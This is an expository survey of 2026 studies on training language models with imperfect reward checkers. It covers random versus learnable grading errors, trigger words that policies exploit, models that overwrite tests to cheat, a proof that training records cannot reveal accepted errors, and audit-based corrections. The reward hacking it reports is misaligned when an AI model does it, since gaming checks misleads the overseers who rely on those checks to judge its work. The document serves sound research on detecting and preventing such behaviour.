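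In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answers, so the researchers could track true accuracy alongside the reward. The models solved roughly a fifth of the sums at the start, and the researchers trained them for 500 steps with DAPO.

A checker's errors can be random or systematic. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right. For example, the checker might accept each wrong answer with a probability of 20 percent, regardless of its content. A systematic error occurs when some feature of the output triggers it, and the policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature.

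The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 new sums after training with one planted error.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that include a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
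| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The last three are small-scale examples of lenient graders. One gives full credit for a near miss, and the other two apply the "contains" rule to an irrelevant word. Under the near-miss rule, the checker was accepting almost every output by about step 50. The outputs for a question then usually got equal rewards, so the model had little to learn from.

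The two words had very different effects under the same rule. With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start and then mostly did the sum correctly. Its accuracy stalled because wrong answers earned the same reward as right ones. Given 16 tries per sum, the Qwen model still solved 90.0 percent, compared with 91.0 percent after clean training, so its main weakness was unreliability. With "python", the model wrote what looked like a program, followed by a made-up result. Accuracy collapsed because this replaced the working that had led to right answers.

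Repeating the main experiments with three random seeds gave the same pattern, as did training a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

When the researchers had the checker accept near misses only above or only below the true value, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided range taught the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

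### Frequency, correctness and payment

To find out what separates "Certainly" from "python", Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, using OLMo. Before training, they measured how often the model wrote each phrase and whether the phrase tended to accompany right answers. The second measure, called conditional advantage, is

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y),$$

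where $S_t$ is the set of outputs containing phrase $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that output $y$ would have under an exact checker. It is positive if outputs with the phrase are right more often than other answers to the same questions.

| Phrase | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
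| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that accompany right answers can spread and cause a plateau even if they are rare at first, because training reinforces them along with the answers. Phrases that accompany wrong answers are more dangerous when they are common. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt without answering. "Let me verify" was rarer and disappeared, leaving accuracy close to that of clean training. In the experiments with biased rubric judges, policies similarly began by exploiting features that good responses often had.

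Gupta and Joshi describe the predictor as the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency, but the four examples don't fit a simple product. The two phrases with negative conditional advantage have products of −0.017 and −0.008, and only the first caused a collapse. The two with positive conditional advantage have products of 0.033 and 0.011, and both did more harm than "let me verify". The frequency and the sign of the conditional advantage therefore have to be considered separately.

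Neither factor accounts for how often the trigger earns undeserved reward, which also matters. When "python" earned it only half the time, the models didn't exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than with a clean checker. At 80 percent, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps. Gupta and Joshi attribute the first result to a low conditional advantage, but conditional advantage depends on true correctness, so it stays the same when the trigger is rewarded less often.

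Competition with honest answers is a more likely explanation. If a trigger gets wrong outputs accepted half the time, they earn an average reward of 0.5, while honest attempts earn an average equal to the model's accuracy. Honest attempts therefore earn more once accuracy passes 50 percent, and a rare trigger may not have spread by then. A trigger that sometimes fails also leaves the model a reason to be right. If the trigger works 80 percent of the time, a wrong output with it earns 0.8 on average and a right one earns 1, whereas if it always works, both earn 1.

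Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as well as it did with a clean checker. Rewarding outputs of a particular length also did little damage in most runs, because the model had difficulty producing outputs within the range. The exception was a length of about 300, which outputs also approached with a clean checker.

A model can learn the missing behavior in earlier training. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, models could cheat on programming tasks by overwriting the tests. Six models first learned from example solutions, of which only 1.2 percent cheated. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their true performance only leveled off.

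### Why random errors do less damage

Suppose a checker accepts a share $a$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $b$ of right ones, both at random. A right answer then earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - a - b.$$

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes training under such errors. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out, and the errors mainly slow this down. If $J$ is zero, training favors neither right nor wrong answers, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. With both error rates at 20 percent, $J$ is 0.6, so right answers still earn clearly more reward on average. Every kind of wrong answer earns the same average reward, so the policy can raise its own average only by being right more often.

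Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this on MBPP, a collection of short programming problems with three tests each. The policy, Qwen3 8B, wrote 16 programs per problem. With probability $p$, the researchers inverted every test result for the whole group, so that passes became failures and failures became passes. Apart from a fixed penalty for badly formatted outputs, this reverses the sign of every advantage $A$. The average signal is therefore

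$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

It still favors the better programs whenever $p$ is below one half. In the experiments, with up to 20 percent noise, the average score late in training was within 1 point of the clean result of 89.0. At 30 percent it was about 2 points below the clean result, and at 40 percent the best score fell by 8 points. The confidence intervals allow somewhat larger losses, up to 2.9 points at 20 percent noise.

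Noise within a group did more harm than noise applied to whole groups. When the researchers inverted the results of individual programs at a rate of 10 percent, the best score was 86.4, compared with 90.0 for clean training. Such noise can rank a bad program above a good one in the same group, while noise applied to a whole group either keeps the order or reverses all of it.

The paper's title is broader than its evidence. Plesner and colleagues drew new noise each time a problem came up, and they say their controlled experiments don't model a verifier's persistent blind spots. They also tried using language models as judges to predict whether each program would pass its tests. The policy's best score was 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4 and then fell to 65.2 while the judge's reward kept rising. These were single runs, but in the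 second the policy seems to have been exploiting the judge rather than just learning slowly.

Even a persistent grading error can be harmless if no one kind of answer triggers it across many questions. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies the original MBPP tests, some of which accept wrong programs every time. According to Gupta and Joshi, these errors raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20, and they didn't become more common over 800 steps. A wrong program that passes the weak tests for one problem probably doesn't help much with the next. By contrast, a search agent can list candidate answers to almost any question.

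The experiments with access rules support the same distinction, since Arunkumar and colleagues found that noise diluted learning without encouraging padding.

### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

The difference between random and learnable errors settles much of the dispute over imperfect verifiers, but not whether random false positives or random false negatives are worse. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and found that random false negatives lowered accuracy faster than random false positives. More attempts per question didn't close the gap with training without grading errors, contrary to the idea that noise only slows learning.

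Gupta and Joshi, however, report a programming experiment from *Rate or Fate?* in which the model did worse with mostly false positives, scoring 14.6, than with mostly false negatives, scoring 16.0. $J$ was 0.3 in both runs, and clean training scored 20.8. In the arithmetic experiments, which error did more harm depended on the model. Random false negatives at a 50 percent rate lowered OLMo's score by 13.5 points and Qwen's by 1.5, while false positives at the same rate lowered OLMo's by 6.1 and Qwen's by 3.4.

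How often the model is right may be part of the explanation, because false positives affect only wrong answers and false negatives only right ones. If a model is right 20 percent of the time, a false-positive rate of 50 percent makes 40 percent of its rewards wrong, while a false-negative rate of 50 percent makes 10 percent wrong. If it is right 90 percent of the time, the figures are 5 and 45 percent. This explanation fits the programming experiment, where scores stayed low, and OLMo, which became very accurate. It doesn't fit Qwen, which also became accurate but lost slightly more from false positives.

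Plesner and colleagues varied the two error rates separately, but their design can't settle the question. If only one of the two errors affects a group of 16 programs, all 16 receive the same result, so the model learns nothing from them, whichever error it was.

The evidence is clearer for systematic errors. Egashira and colleagues had one checker reject every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo fooled the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both continued to improve at arithmetic. A model can often get around a false negative while still learning the task, but a learnable false positive rewards it for getting around the task itself. The exception is a checker that rejects every answer in a subject, because the model then has nothing to learn from in that subject.

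Gupta and Joshi conclude that most of the apparent contradictions disappear once researchers separate these kinds of error, but some differences between models remain. In one study they describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500 with the rewards inverted for 40 percent of questions, compared with 75.9 percent without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 percent inverted, although $J$ was still 0.4. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so the literature may overstate how well models generally tolerate noise.

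### Correct, wrongly accepted and rejected outputs

A formula based only on error rates treats all wrong answers alike. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, instead divide outputs into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones. Let $p_G$, $p_H$ and $p_N$ be the probabilities that the policy produces each kind. Then

$$p = p_G + p_H, \qquad q = \frac{p_H}{p},$$

where $p$ is the share of outputs that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The average reward is $p$, so it doesn't depend on $q$ at all. For simplicity, Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never changes, that it accepts every correct output, and that training follows the exact gradient of the reward in very small steps.

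The simplest such policy has one output of each kind, and each output has one adjustable score $\theta$. Its probability is proportional to $e^\theta$. Training then raises the two accepted outputs' scores at the rates

$$\dot\theta_G = p_G(1-p), \qquad \dot\theta_H = p_H(1-p),$$

where the dot means the rate of change. Both outputs earn the same reward, but the one that the policy already gives more often gains faster. Subtracting the rates gives

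$$\dot\theta_H - \dot\theta_G = (1-p)(p_H - p_G).$$

So $q$ grows only if accepted errors are already more common than correct outputs, meaning $q$ is above one half. The table applies these equations to two policies. Both start with 40 percent of their outputs accepted, but one quarter of those are wrong in the first policy and three quarters in the second.

| Accepted outputs | First policy: correct | First policy: accepted errors | Second policy: correct | Second policy: accepted errors |
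|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 70% | 58% | 12% | 12% | 58% |
| 90% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 99% | 95% | 4% | 4% | 95% |

The two policies have the same reward in every row, but the first becomes almost always right and the second almost always wrong. The second policy's accuracy rises slightly at first because training takes probability from rejected outputs faster than accepted errors displace correct outputs.

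### When outputs share parameters

A neural network doesn't have a separate score for each output. A change to its weights that makes one output more likely also affects others. Moya and colleagues describe this with three vectors, $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$. Each is the gradient of the log probability of one kind of output, so it gives the direction in which to change the weights to make that kind more likely. The share $q$ grows exactly when

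$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The second term is never negative, and for given vectors it grows with $q$. It arises because training also reinforces accepted errors. The first term can have either sign. It is positive if changes that favor correct outputs over rejected ones also tend to favor accepted errors over correct outputs. In the simplest policy, the first term is −1 and the second is $2q$, which gives the threshold of one half.

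Suppose instead that a single weight controls how many topics a response covers. Rejected responses cover one topic, correct responses cover two, and padded responses, which the grader wrongly accepts, cover three. Raising the weight makes correct responses more likely relative to rejected ones, and padded responses more likely still. The first term is $(3-2)(2-1) = 1$, so $q$ grows however small it starts. If correct responses covered three topics and the accepted errors covered two, the condition would be $-2 + q > 0$, which is impossible, so the errors would always become less likely.

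In simulations with shared parameters, Moya and colleagues found that $q$ could grow from a starting value of 0.3. In that run, accuracy rose and then fell. Accuracy fell throughout when $q$ started at 0.5 and rose throughout when $q$ started at 0.1.

The arithmetic experiments roughly agree with this picture. OLMo solved about 16 percent of sums at the start, so wrong outputs with "reason step by" would have made up about 40 percent of accepted outputs, and wrong outputs with "let me verify" about 25 percent. The first phrase took over and the second disappeared. That would put the threshold between 25 and 40 percent, below the simplest policy's threshold of 50 percent. The comparison is rough because the experiments used a different training method and the model's accuracy varied between questions.

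The condition also applies only to the policy at one point in training, because the vectors keep changing. To calculate $s_G$ and $s_H$, a developer would have to know which accepted outputs are wrong.

### What training records can't reveal

Training produces a detailed record of prompts, outputs, rewards and weight updates. Moya and colleagues prove that this record alone can't reveal accepted errors.

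Suppose a verifier accepts both "Paris" and "Paris or Lyon" as the capital of France. In one case the developer considers both answers correct, and in the other only "Paris". The verifier gives the same rewards in both cases, so with the same random choices, the policy makes the same first update, then produces the same outputs, and so on through training. The training records are therefore identical, and any alarm based on them must go off as often when the verifier accepts no wrong answers as when it accepts some.

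Knowing that some accepted outputs are wrong doesn't help identify which ones. For any division of the accepted outputs into right and wrong, the training record fits both that division and the one with every label reversed. A program that labels an accepted output from the record will be right under one division and wrong under the other. Similarly, no correction based only on the record can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct outputs, because reversing the labels swaps the two.

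This also applies to the common penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If $K$ is the average divergence that the penalty limits, the probability of accepted errors can't change by more than $\sqrt{K/2}$. With $K = 0.02$, the limit is 10 percentage points. The penalty can therefore keep rare errors fairly rare, but it can also preserve errors that were common at the start.

The proof covers only guarantees that hold without any other knowledge of the task, so it doesn't imply that every monitor fails in practice. A reader who knows that France has only one capital can see the problem with "Paris or Lyon", and the renaming test for logic rules similarly relies on knowing that a real rule shouldn't depend on names. A second, stricter verifier can also provide such knowledge. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* compares faulty and strict verifiers on outputs generated for testing. One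 faulty math verifier accepted 83 percent of the wrong outputs, often because the right number appeared before the final answer, while the strict version accepted none of them.

### Auditing a sample of accepted outputs

Moya and colleagues propose using audits, which are trusted judgments of whether an accepted output is correct. Let $g$ be the gradient of the reward and $h$ the gradient of the probability of audited errors. Training then follows

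$$\dot\theta = g - \lambda P_\perp h,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, and $P_\perp$ removes the part of $h$ that points along $g$. The correction therefore doesn't change how fast acceptance is growing at that moment. Since the verifier accepts all correct outputs, any probability that the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct outputs. Without $P_\perp$, the correction initially made both less likely in a simulation.

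They tested the method on a task in which Qwen2-0.5B had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits but errors before them, so copying it earned full reward. The model first learned from a set of examples, of which 30 percent were correct, 30 percent were wrong but accepted by the verifier, and 40 percent were rejected.

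| Training | Correct on test prompts |
|---|---|
| GRPO without audits | 2.2% |
| GRPO, all accepted outputs audited | 97.2% |
| GRPO, a random quarter of accepted outputs audited | 95.2% |

Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the test outputs, almost all of which were wrong. The starting examples contained as many accepted errors as correct outputs, which is the balance point for the simplest policy. Copying a hint is probably easier to learn than applying the rules, and this may have pushed the model toward the errors.

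Auditing a quarter of accepted outputs is expensive if each audit needs an expert. A developer can audit fewer at random and give each one more weight, but this makes the estimated correction noisier. The audits here were also free of mistakes, and a small model had only one obvious way to cheat, which matters because audits help only with errors that resemble those already found.

Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler use of trusted checks, replacing the faulty checker with the exact one at regular intervals. Doing this on one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse with "python" took an exact check on every second step. In most cases the policy still kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty checker would still have accepted almost any wrong answer, but the policy now gave fewer of them.
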